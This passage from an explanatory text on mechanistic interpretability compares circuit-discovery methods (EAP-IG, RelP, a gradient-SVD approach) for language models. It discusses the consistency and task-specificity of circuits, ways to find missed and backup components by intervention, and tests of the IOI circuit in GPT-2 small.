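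| | Heads and MLPs, EAP-IG | Heads and MLPs, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency (median) | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap (percentage points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

The same heads and MLPs recurred across most examples of a task, but removing another task's circuit did almost as much damage as removing the task's own. Neurons were far more task-specific, but few recurred from one example to the next.

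Li and Subramani also removed random sets with the same number of heads and MLPs. On most tasks, this did less damage than removing the circuit, so the high-scoring components do matter. But they often matter for every task. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in all six EAP-IG circuits, and 14 of them were MLPs. One of the three heads mostly attended to the start of the text, whatever the prompt was about.

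Zero ablation isn't the main reason for the low specificity, since the gaps rose only to 1.6 points for heads and 6.9 points for MLPs with mean ablation. But a gap could also be small if removing any of the circuits nearly destroyed the model's accuracy, because the remaining accuracies would all be close to the minimum.

These results also affect how we interpret overlap between circuits. Li and Subramani cite earlier work that found that 78% of the attention heads in GPT-2 Medium's IOI circuit are also in its circuit for identifying the colours of objects. The two tasks may share an algorithm, but shared heads alone don't prove it, because unrelated tasks might need those heads too.

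In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) try to get more consistent circuits without contrasting prompts. Unlike input-times-gradient scoring, their method uses gradients with respect to the model's weights. For each task, they take 100 examples with five paraphrases each and average each example's gradients over its paraphrases, so that the effects of wording tend to cancel. They then use a singular value decomposition, which finds the main directions in a set of vectors, to extract what the 100 averaged gradients have in common in each layer. A head scores high if it has a large share in these directions and the examples' gradients in its layer point the same way.

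On IOI in GPT-2 small, the method's top ten heads all belonged to the 26-head circuit, as did EAP-IG's. The method's rankings were about as good as those of EAP and its variants on the tasks the researchers compared. These results show that one can find important heads without a contrast, but not that the ranking would stay the same with other paraphrases. The researchers say the choice of paraphrases needs further study. The method's score also doesn't estimate the effect of any particular intervention.

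They found that nine heads in the first three layers helped on all twelve tasks, while a set of late heads chosen for IOI raised the logit difference only on IOI, by 0.67. Individual heads in late layers may therefore be more task-specific than Li and Subramani's circuits, many of which were mostly MLPs. But the two studies used different models and tests, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Checking by intervention

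Patching the highest-scoring components exposes false positives, but it doesn't solve the problem with backups because it changes only one component at a time.

We can look for missed components by patching a random sample of those with low scores. If all 100 components in a sample have negligible effects, we can be about 95% confident that no more than 3% of the low-scoring components have large effects, because $0.97^{100}$ is about 0.05. But in a search over 100,000 components, 3% is 3,000, so we could easily miss a rare but important component. We also can't detect backup components this way unless we remove the components they back up.

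To find backup components, we can remove the top-scoring components together and recompute all the scores with them still removed. This takes one more forward and backward pass. In the earlier example, the backup head now adds 2.8, so its score is 2.8 instead of zero. Wang and colleagues found their backup heads in much the same way, but with patching instead of gradients. As a control, we can remove a random set of components of the same number and type to see how much of the damage would happen anyway. We can also measure the damage on unrelated tasks to test whether it is specific to the behaviour.

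None of these interventions shows what a head computes. Wang and colleagues tested their interpretation of the name movers separately. They took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP, passed it through the head's value and output matrices, and checked whether the same name was among the five highest logits. The name was among them in over 95% of cases for all three name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head. A head's role in a circuit can also differ from its usual one. Induction heads normally continue a repeated sequence, but in the IOI circuit their output helps to mark where the repeated name first occurred.

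An explanation of a circuit should also predict how the model behaves on new prompts. Since the IOI circuit relies on detecting the repeated name, Wang and colleagues added a sentence that repeated the other name too, such as "Mary had a good day." GPT-2 small then ranked the wrong name above the right one in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned the already repeated name, the error rate was 0.4%, so the added length wasn't the cause. The researchers acknowledge that someone could have found these prompts without knowing the circuit, and say they don't fully understand how the model processes them.
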